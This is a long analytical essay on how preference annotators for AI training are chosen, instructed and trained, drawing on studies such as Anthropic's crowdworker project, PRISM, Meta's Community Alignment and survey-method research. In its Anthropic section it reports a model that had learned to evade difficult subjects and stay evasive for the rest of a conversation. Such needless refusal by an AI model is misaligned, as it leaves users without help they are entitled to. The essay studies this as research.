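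| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

The last column matters because a majority verdict corrects mistakes but hides real differences in taste, so it suits questions of fact better than descriptions of what a community thinks. Under the authority role, majority rule may still be an acceptable way to settle the matter, as in an election, although Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt even that.

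Low agreement is also not a sign of failure when the goal is to collect a range of views. The kappa of 0.20 in the descriptive group of Röttger's experiment could accurately reflect how 20 people differed.

### Whether calibration undermines representation

Coyne argues that a project can't treat annotators both as an authority and as an extension of the developer. If their judgements count because they represent the public, they must be independent of the developer, and they lose that independence when the developer selects them for agreement, calibrates them with worked examples or overrides them.

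Gold questions that test a preference can make a representative group of annotators unrepresentative. Suppose a developer recruits 100 people who match the population, of whom 60 like detailed answers and 40 like brief ones. Everyone takes a test of ten gold questions. Six contrast a sensible answer with a plainly wrong one, and everyone gets those right. The other four have the brief answer as the correct label. People who like detail score 60%, people who like brevity score 100%, and a pass mark of 75% removes all 60 of the first group. The remaining 40 might still match the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but they would all choose the short necklace answer, even though most of the population prefers the long one. Without the four questions about brevity, all 100 people would have passed.

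Feedback can have the same effect without any dismissals if annotators learn to give the answer the developer expects. So Coyne seems to be right about calibration on contested questions, but the argument is weaker against worked examples in general. Coyne, following the philosopher David Estlund, uses juries to show how authority and evidence can go together, since people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But a judge can explain the law and the procedure to a jury without telling it what verdict to reach, and an example that explains what "slightly better" means leaves the annotator's verdict equally open. In practice, though, developers may not notice which of their own opinions are contested.

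Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't track the developer's opinion and an outside standard at once. Coyne allows an exception when the developer wants to follow that outside standard. For example, if a developer wants its model to respect a community's sense of what is offensive, the best annotators are people who know the community, even if they have never thought about the developer.

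Coyne assigns annotators a role according to the kind of question. Questions of fact call for evidence from people who know the subject, and questions about community standards call for evidence about the community. Where people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, the developer may impose its own view or give annotators the authority to decide. On style, Coyne leans towards the developer, because it owns the model and has a reputation to protect, though annotators may know better what customers like. The disagreement over length in the necklace pair is mostly about style, so on this account a developer that insists on short answers wrongs nobody. The case for asking annotators for their own judgement is much stronger for offensive language or political controversy.

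Coyne's example of political controversy, however, is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne places this decision under the annotators' authority while accepting that there is a factual answer. A representative panel could then vote for the model to stay silent about an established fact. Anyone who thinks a model should state such facts regardless will want to limit what the panel may decide.

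Because different questions call for different roles, Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into parts, with separate annotators, instructions and checks for each. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each part counts. Without the split, a company could advertise its labels as the public's judgement while calibrating the annotators to its own views, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it still controlled. Coyne likens this risk to "agency laundering".

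### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In an early Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They did this more for convenience than on principle, because they wanted to test training techniques, not define the two words. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

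The crowdworkers, based in the United States, talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their conversations rather than by agreement. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well.

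The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the chance-corrected figure is 0.26, compared with 0.54 in OpenAI's second summarising project. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, but suspect that the sample was unrepresentative. They also found that people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the responses were harder to tell apart. When annotators are meant to supply independent evidence, low agreement doesn't show whether they did the job well or badly, since both thoughtful dissent and carelessness can produce it.

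The crowdworkers were less free than the summary suggests. In expanded instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic asked them to use their overall judgement but also graded sample responses. One sample gave an exact price of $317 to a user who had asked about flights from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called this "a terrible response" because the assistant couldn't have known the price. It approved of a response that admitted this and offered a rough estimate, and ranked a bare refusal slightly lower. Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its regular workers on Slack. Coyne criticises these discussions for diluting the workers' judgement with the company's. It would be fairer to say that the project taught a standard of honesty and left most other questions open.

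One result was a model that avoided difficult subjects. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's paper on training with written principles, reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation. The crowdworkers may have rewarded evasion partly because they were asked to pick the more harmful of two responses. An evasive response is rarely the more harmful one, so it would win without anyone having said that evasion was good. For the later evaluations, the paper reports, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. In Coyne's terms, this instruction moved Anthropic some way from evidence towards extension.

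It is also hard to infer the crowdworkers' values from the labels. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from Anthropic's dataset by the value each expressed, placing 37% under information seeking and only 3% under justice and human or animal rights. But they included rejected responses as well as chosen ones, so the figures mostly reflect what the conversations were about.

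### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to record how people differ. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched participants to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Each of these two samples had 300 people, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project on personalised models. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the group as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

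Participants first described their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then held six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones.

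Kirk and colleagues gave the models stricter instructions, telling them to stay within 50 words to reduce fatigue and stop length from affecting the ratings. Both necklace answers would have exceeded that limit. Participants were free to disagree about content, but the limit largely removed length, one of the most common reasons for disagreement.

The models' rankings varied with who judged them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Differences in the topics people chose could explain some of this variation, but differences remained when people asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

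Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a few participants chose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, let each group pick its favourite, and measured how well the choice suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated lower, and groups made up of one kind of person, such as men, tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it beside three others.

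Recruiting representative annotators doesn't settle what a developer should do with their views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate whose preferences to use from how the model should behave. The model could present a range of views, adapt to a perspective that the user specifies, or give answers in the proportions that a population would. A developer that averages all labels into one reward has not chosen any of these options.

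### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has more annotators than PRISM and more judgements from each. Its 3,603 annotators, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made over 233,000 comparisons, choosing one of four responses each time. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same prompt. Such comparisons are rare in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts.

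The instructions included the line "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value" under the heading "Personal Opinion Only". Annotators were also told to ignore news and social media and rely on their own thoughts and feelings, which is a strange request because most people's opinions about politics or religion come partly from what they have read and heard.

Meta still trained and tested the annotators. Everyone completed ten practice tasks, some of which checked attention. In one kind of test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one response was an essay. The others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests during training. Auditors also read annotators' explanations of their choices, and Meta removed more than 350 people over the project for repeated failures. Careful annotators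 with unusual opinions can still pass the attention tests. The audits are less clearly neutral, since an auditor might mistake an unfamiliar reason for a poor one.

Before collecting these labels, Zhang and colleagues at Meta had surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Respondents chose among four responses to everyday prompts. Some responses leaned towards traditional values and others towards secular ones, economic security or self-expression. People in every country differed widely. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

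The 41% needs a qualification because the main analysis excluded every choice of one of the four options, which was always a standard answer from a Llama model. That answer usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, so it gave those values an extra option. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The survey is good evidence that many people want something other than the standard answer, but it doesn't show that most people dislike it.

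Letting annotators choose for themselves is of little use if all the options are alike. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every response is secular, an annotator who wants comfort from her faith can't record that preference. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model contained one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Community Alignment used this method.

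### What annotators still need to be told

Annotators asked for their own preferences still need to be told how the task works, what each point on the scale means and whether ties are allowed. They also need to be told that they may disagree with other annotators, because those who have worked on other annotation projects may assume there is a hidden correct answer and try to guess it.

Above all, she needs to know whose preference to report. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that a plain choice between two answers doesn't let annotators separate what they like from what they think is good for the public. An instruction for the necklace pair could deal with that as follows:

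1. Read both answers to the end. Imagine that you are buying the gift, and choose the answer you would rather receive.
2. Don't guess what we or other people would choose. We will not mark your choice as right or wrong, or remove you for disagreeing with others.
3. Choose "significantly" if you would be disappointed to get the other answer. Choose "slightly" if you would be content with either but lean towards one.
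4. If you have no preference, choose "no preference". If you don't know enough to judge, choose "can't tell".
5. If you think that an answer contains a false statement, mark the statement in the separate box, whichever answer you chose.
6. In a second question, tell us which answer you think the assistant should give to people in general. It may differ from your first choice.

This version, unlike the earlier prescriptive one, has no rules about length or formatting. An annotator who prefers the 356-word response about necklaces can choose it, and one who thinks most people want a shorter response can record that separately. Annotators can also choose "No preference" instead of inventing an opinion, which matters because some labels may not reflect any real preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues.

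### Small pools, vague questions and confident errors

Critics can object that small pools of annotators don't represent any wider population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of people, and mention a project that needed 641 annotators for just 15 items. If ten randomly chosen people split evenly, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way. Meta's annotators were not chosen at random. Meta aimed to match the users of generative AI in each country, but 69% of its Indian annotators were men, people over 55 often needed help by video call, and everyone had to know some English. Meta later built a balanced subset of 2,215 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity but not education, and warned against treating it as fully representative.

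This is a serious objection to treating annotators' judgements as authoritative, which requires proper representation, but a weaker one to using them as evidence. Ten people can't establish what a country thinks about one prompt, but responses to thousands of prompts can reveal patterns, such as a group that consistently wants religious comfort. The alternative is usually to rely on the developer's own staff, a smaller and less varied group, and PRISM's simulations suggest that larger and more mixed groups choose better for others.

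Another objection is that annotators interpret vague questions differently. "Which response is more helpful?" could mean helpful to the annotator, to most users or according to company policy, and Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains low agreement across the field. Röttger's experiment, in which people given only a short definition fell back on their own views, is consistent with this. But a question can specify whose preference to report without prescribing the answer, as "Which would you rather receive?" does. This won't make annotators agree, but it makes their disagreement easier to interpret.

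The hardest objection to this view is that annotators who rely on their own judgement may reward confident errors. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. In a separate test, the researchers' reward model scored a polished explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know", although the explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. Researchers wrote that example by hand, and it was probably unlike anything in the model's training data, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Teaching annotators doesn't guarantee that they will avoid such errors either, since Anthropic's expanded instructions had warned crowdworkers to be very suspicious of links.

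The best reply is to concede the point and limit the view to questions of preference. Whether a link works or how many electors there are has a right answer, and nobody needs a representative sample to find it. A developer can send those questions to people with the knowledge and time to check them, and ask everyone else only which of two accurate answers they prefer. This works less well when accuracy and preference are hard to separate, as in medical advice, where an annotator may like an answer because of a reassuring claim she cannot tell is false.

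## The view that annotation is a survey and the question must be designed

On a third view, a preference label is an answer to a survey question, and people regularly answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Annotators therefore often lack the judgements that the other two views assume a developer can override or record. The developer has to design and test the question before it can learn much from the answers.

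Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two answers on several issues were barely related. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, attributed such answers to people trying to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes greatly.

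The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that even people who care about a question may have no ready answer to it, so they build one from whatever seems relevant at the time. This would explain why people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, and why some people choose one option but then give the rejected one a higher score.

Few people have a settled view on how long an answer about necklaces should be. An annotator who has just struggled through a badly formatted answer may notice that the next one has a numbered list, while an annotator in a hurry may notice that it is three hundred words longer. If choices depend on what annotators happen to notice, then the wording of the question, the order of the answers and the scale are part of the instructions, even when the guidelines never mention length.

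The argument is weaker when one answer is plainly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than stating a political opinion, and that people probably have stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear. They are concerned with harm, political neutrality, emotional support and similar matters.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds, and propose a sign by which to recognise each:

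| Kind of answer | What happens | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Scores for the same item swing widely over time, and nothing in the item could explain a preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference from whatever stands out | Scores change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
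| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the item, rushes or misunderstands the scale | Choices change with the order of the answers, or an obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Answers stay much the same over time and across wordings, and fit the annotator's answers to related items | Train on it |

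These tests all look for inconsistency, so they miss annotators who interpret the question differently from one another but apply their own interpretation consistently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and another practical. Each could be consistent across repeated questions, and a developer would mistake their disagreement for a difference in values. The developer would have to compare patterns of answers between groups or ask annotators what they thought the question meant to discover the problem.

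### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often annotators contradict themselves, counting each time someone gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They report that the typical participant in PRISM did this on 56% of similar pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the typical annotator did so on 37%.

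Neither figure is a good estimate of inconsistency. The researchers matched items by the similarity of their prompts, but PRISM participants usually rated several models' answers to the same message, so many of the PRISM pairs may consist of a good answer and a bad one. The PluriHarms comparison used seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. About 106 of the 240 large gaps they counted in PluriHarms came from annotators who gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as they should.

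A stricter analysis of PRISM by Ghafouri and colleagues is more convincing. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

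One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores are unlikely to reflect any preference. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive. A reply that only repeated the user's message received 47 and then 1, probably because the participant hadn't read it properly the first time.

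These 44 cases can't show how common each kind of answer is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also relied heavily on the content of the conversation. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they assumed that nobody has preferences about greetings. Carelessness could produce the same scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which makes it less likely that carelessness explains all of them.

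PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that it classed as having the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and at least one decision is doubtful. In a pair about finding flaws in an app, one prompt specifies "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". Under the researchers' criteria, a stated intention to avoid harm is a reason for a lower score, so an annotator who scored these prompts differently may have been reading carefully. The results still suggest that wording considerably affects a minority of harm ratings, but the size of that minority is uncertain.

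### What the consistency filter removed

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. How to interpret these figures depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency.

Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept the assignments on which all three agreed. They then calculated the variance of each annotator's scores within a theme and divided it by the average variance of random sets of the same annotator's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator scored prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that those scores varied about as much as the annotator's scores in general.

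The researchers split annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half's. If the halves contribute equally, the overall average lies midway between their averages, so removing the less consistent half raises it by half that difference, about 6.6 points.

To study majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, but the total of 28 would be about 18.7% of 150 prompts. If that is where the figure came from, removing the less consistent half reversed only 17 of the 150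 verdicts, or about 11%.

The measure is a bigger problem. Suppose an annotator gives 10 to a question about mixing alcohol with a prescription drug and 90 to a request for an illegal drug recipe. Both prompts concern drugs, so the large difference counts towards inconsistency, although the ratings don't contradict each other. An annotator who gave both prompts 90 because drugs are dangerous would look more consistent. The filter may therefore have favoured people who judge by topic over people who judge each request separately, which could partly explain why the "consistent" half was stricter.

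### Asking about facts and asking for a verdict

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides better experimental evidence that changing the question changes the label. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules about dogs and guidelines for online comments, each of which prohibited three features. One group of crowdworkers, the fact group, never saw the rules and answered whether each feature was present, such as whether a dog was large. The researchers recorded a violation if an annotator found any of the three. The rule group read the rules and decided whether each image or comment broke them. For each set of rules, 20 people in each group judged 2,000 images or comments.

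The fact group's answers produced more violations in all four settings, even though the two methods should have given the same result, since a violation depended only on the three features. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments. It remained when the researchers told another fact group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken verdict could harm someone.

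Some of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the answers. If people wrongly report an absent feature 5% of the time, three questions will produce a false violation in 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of cases. But the rule group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so these errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

The result matters for projects that build preference labels out of smaller judgements. In guideline-centred annotation, for example, the label calculated from the marked guidelines may differ from the one the same annotators would have given directly. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, models trained on the fact group's labels were worse at predicting the rule group's verdicts, by about as much as if 20–40% of the training labels had been noise. A developer should therefore ask annotators for the judgement it wants the model to learn.

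### Telling annotators that they are training an AI

Annotators may also answer differently if they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. The amounts ranged from $1 to $6, and each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

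Treiman, Ho and Kool reported in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people would give up money to teach an AI to make fair offers. In later experiments, published in 2024, people who thought they were training an AI changed their choices for the same purpose, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. They kept this up in a later session, even after the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train anything.

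Splitting money is very different from comparing answers about jewellery, so the effect may not be the same size. But preference annotators generally know that they are training a model. One who would enjoy the long necklace answer might choose the short one to discourage chatbots from rambling. Her label would then record how she thinks a model should behave, even if the developer had asked what she liked. Hiding the purpose would be a poor remedy, since people should know what they are working on. It would be better to tell everyone the same thing and ask separately which answer they like and how they think a model should behave.

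### Rewording the guidelines

It is often useful to test an instruction by rewording it without changing its meaning and checking whether the labels change. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite an experiment in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. They credit it to Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek (2014), in *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German*. That paper describes no such experiment and contains neither figure, so the claim needs another source before anyone relies on it.

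Benikova and colleagues revised their guidelines for marking names in German text. Four annotators helped find unclear rules and reached an average kappa of 0.63. Three new annotators, who received only the revised guidelines, reached 0.74 and worked 50% faster. This suggests that clearer guidelines help, but the new annotators may also have been better at the task.

Subasic and colleagues also ran a study in which ten annotators scored 650 items under instructions with varied wording. The average kappa was 0.71. Without a comparable figure for annotators who worked from unchanged instructions, it is impossible to tell whether, or by how much, the rewording reduced agreement.

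### Ratings and comparisons

The format of the question matters too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested the common belief that comparisons give better data than ratings. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset in two formats, at different times. In one format, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or "none" and marked the size of the difference. Two students judged each pair.

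Agreement was similar in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, or 0.38 and 0.40 when considering only which answer won. The labels differed more between formats. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, while two different students made the same direct choice 59% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was somewhat higher within a student than between students. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up about 12% of cases.

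Items that caused strong disagreement in one format mostly didn't do so in the other, so Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. That goes a little too far, because the students never did the same task twice, and some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency that would have appeared even in the same format. The instructions were also deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, which left plenty of room for students to change their minds.

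The study undermines the assumption that comparisons are automatically more reliable. It also shows that a high kappa can't settle which format to use, because annotators can agree to a similar degree in each format while judging somewhat different things.

### Designing the necklace question

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to ask "Which do you prefer?" or "Which better serves this user?" about the necklace pair. An annotator who loves detail could honestly choose the long answer when asked the first question and the short answer when asked the second, because she thinks someone who asks a brief question wants a quick reply.

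"Which do you prefer?" suits a developer who wants to record annotators' tastes, but it doesn't specify whether annotators should answer as the person buying the gift, as a reader or as someone training a model. "Which better serves this user?" directs attention to the buyer, but annotators have to guess what a stranger wants. "Better serves" could also mean either pleasing the buyer or helping the buyer choose a better necklace.

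A small pilot can expose such ambiguities. After labelling a few pairs, each participant should explain in their own words what they thought the question meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews with 10 to 20 annotators for the most thorough projects. If some participants describe the task as picking the answer they would enjoy reading, and others as picking what a shop assistant ought to say, the developer should rewrite the question. "Imagine that you sent this message. Which answer would help you more in choosing the gift?" rules out several of those readings. The developer should then test the new wording on people who haven't heard the discussion, as happened in the German project, because those who have heard it will already know what the developer means.

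The pilot is too small to measure the effect of wording. If 12 of 20 people choose the long answer under one wording and 7 of 20 under the other, the difference is 25 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 30. With 200 people for each wording, the margin would fall below 10.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items during the main work, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds 500 labels to 10,000 and $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even 20 give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency. An annotator who would repeat her choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Repeats are therefore more useful for checking a question across all annotators than for ranking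 individuals.

The developer should randomize the order of the answers. If the short necklace answer wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, coming first adds about ten points, and the average, 60%, is a fairer estimate of its support. If every annotator sees it first, the developer can't separate the effect of position from the annotators' preference.

Annotators also need a "no preference" option. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose it in 20% of comparisons, where a forced choice would have recorded a preference they didn't report. Tired annotators can also use the option to avoid deciding, so the developer can later show a sample of the ties again and check whether people who look more closely favour one side.

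### Consistent mistakes and honest doubt

Good survey design can't ensure that annotators are right. An annotator who believes that the United States has 270 presidential electors will prefer the wrong answer however the developer words the question or orders the answers. One who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat test that keeps the order and wording the same, and most that change them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency isn't enough for validity.

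They also say consistency is necessary, which is harder to accept. Their fourth category includes genuine preferences that haven't settled, and they concede that someone who chooses an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. A repeat test can easily fail to distinguish such a person from someone with no preference. An annotator who chooses the short necklace answer 60% of the time would make the same choice twice with probability 0.60² + 0.40², or 52%, compared with 50% for someone who clicks at random.

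Discarding labels that change when the question is repeated also exaggerates the preferences that remain. Suppose each annotator chooses the short answer with probability 0.75 each time. About 56% choose it twice, about 6% choose the long answer twice, and the other 38% change their minds. If the developer keeps only the pairs of labels that agree, the short answer wins 90% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap doubles from 1.1 to 2.2 because the filter has removed the labels that showed annotators' uncertainty.

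Filtering annotators can also change the standard that the labels reflect. If a developer had kept only the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators, it would have trained on stricter judgements of harm. The developer might want a stricter model, but it should make that choice openly rather than let it be a side effect of quality control.

A safer approach is to compare an annotator's difficult items with her easy ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using items with obvious answers to measure how much attentive people vary, and reviewing cases by hand before excluding anyone. If an annotator contradicts herself about a reply that merely repeats the user's message, she probably isn't reading, and the developer loses little by dropping her labels. If she contradicts herself only on pairs like the necklace answers, the developer should keep both labels, because one vote for each answer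 is a fair record of her indecision.

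## The view that annotators are learners who need proper training

A fourth view treats judging answers as a skill, which people learn by practising and finding out where they went wrong. An annotator who has only read the guidelines is like a new examiner who has read the marking scheme but never marked an essay. Few exam boards would let that examiner start on real candidates' work, and supporters of this view think companies training language models should be just as careful.

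This view is about method, so it is compatible with the other views. A developer could teach its own standard this way, and a developer that wants annotators' own opinions could still train them to use the scale.

Other fields have long trained people to judge alike. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, traces the research back at least to 1948, when a paper noted that training had improved American army officers' ratings of their soldiers. Social scientists also expect to train the coders who sort texts into categories for content analysis. According to Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited*, this training typically includes interactive feedback, and the first round sometimes becomes a pilot because it leads the team to change the categories.

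Papers that present datasets for language technology rarely mention anything similar. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which used human annotators. Of those that did, 18% reported training the annotators, 8% giving them feedback on their work, and 22% running a pilot study. Only one paper mentioned training experts, although experts in a subject may know nothing about the labels or the software.

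These figures may understate how much training took place, because Klie and colleagues could count only what the papers reported. They assume that many more projects trained their annotators, especially those that hired contractors. On the other hand, their sample leaned towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so they expect it to show better practice than is typical of the field. It also covered text datasets of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often AI companies train preference annotators.

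There is some direct evidence that reading a standard isn't enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of handlers of specialist search dogs, found that a written list of benchmarks for each level of performance was insufficient for at least some raters. The researchers suggest that handlers may also need to see examples of each level and discuss them.

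### Frame-of-reference training

The best-tested way to do this is frame-of-reference training, which the psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. It tries to give all raters the same picture of what good, middling and poor performance look like. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested an early version, which the thesis calls accuracy training. Students watched videos of managers talking with a problem employee and rated each manager from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The training took about an hour and a half and had five parts:

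1. **Define the dimensions.** The trainer explained that a job has several sides and went through the meaning of each quality, such as resolving conflict or developing the employee.
2. **Show behaviour at each level.** The group discussed what a manager would do to earn each score. A manager who deserved a 7 for developing the employee might set up a specific development programme and fix dates for reviewing progress.
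3. **Practise.** The students watched and rated two managers, using the form they would use later.
4. **Compare with reference ratings.** The trainer told them how accurate their ratings had been.
5. **Discuss.** The students talked about the ratings they had given.

The reference ratings were average scores from 14 experts, who had studied the scripts before watching the videos. The scripts portrayed managers at chosen levels of each quality, so they partly determined the "right" score. Preference projects seldom have this advantage, because most pairs of answers are written without an intended winner.

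The same steps would work for the necklace question. The trainer might define one dimension as how well an answer helps the buyer decide, then show one pair of answers that differ slightly on it and another that differ greatly. Annotators would label some practice pairs, see the reference labels and the reasons for them, and discuss the pairs they had judged differently. OpenAI did something close to this in its second summarising project, where new annotators saw the researchers' choice and the reason for it right after making their own.

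### How much it improves ratings

*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, pooled the existing experiments on four kinds of training. Gorman gives its average effect for frame-of-reference training, compared with control training or none, as d = 0.83, which is large for a session that may last only an hour or two. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At this effect size, if accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

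Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies and again found that the training worked. The greatest gains seemed to be in behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters noticed people doing, and in Borman's differential accuracy.

Differential accuracy measures how closely a rater's scores for different people correlate with the reference scores on a single quality. Suppose three managers deserve 4, 5 and 6 for resolving conflict, and a strict rater gives them 2, 3 and 4. Every score is two points too low, but the correlation is perfect. The low scores would matter to an employer who dismisses everyone below 4, but not to a developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better, because the strict rater still puts them in the right order. Differential accuracy, which improved most, is therefore close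 to the kind of accuracy needed for preference labels.

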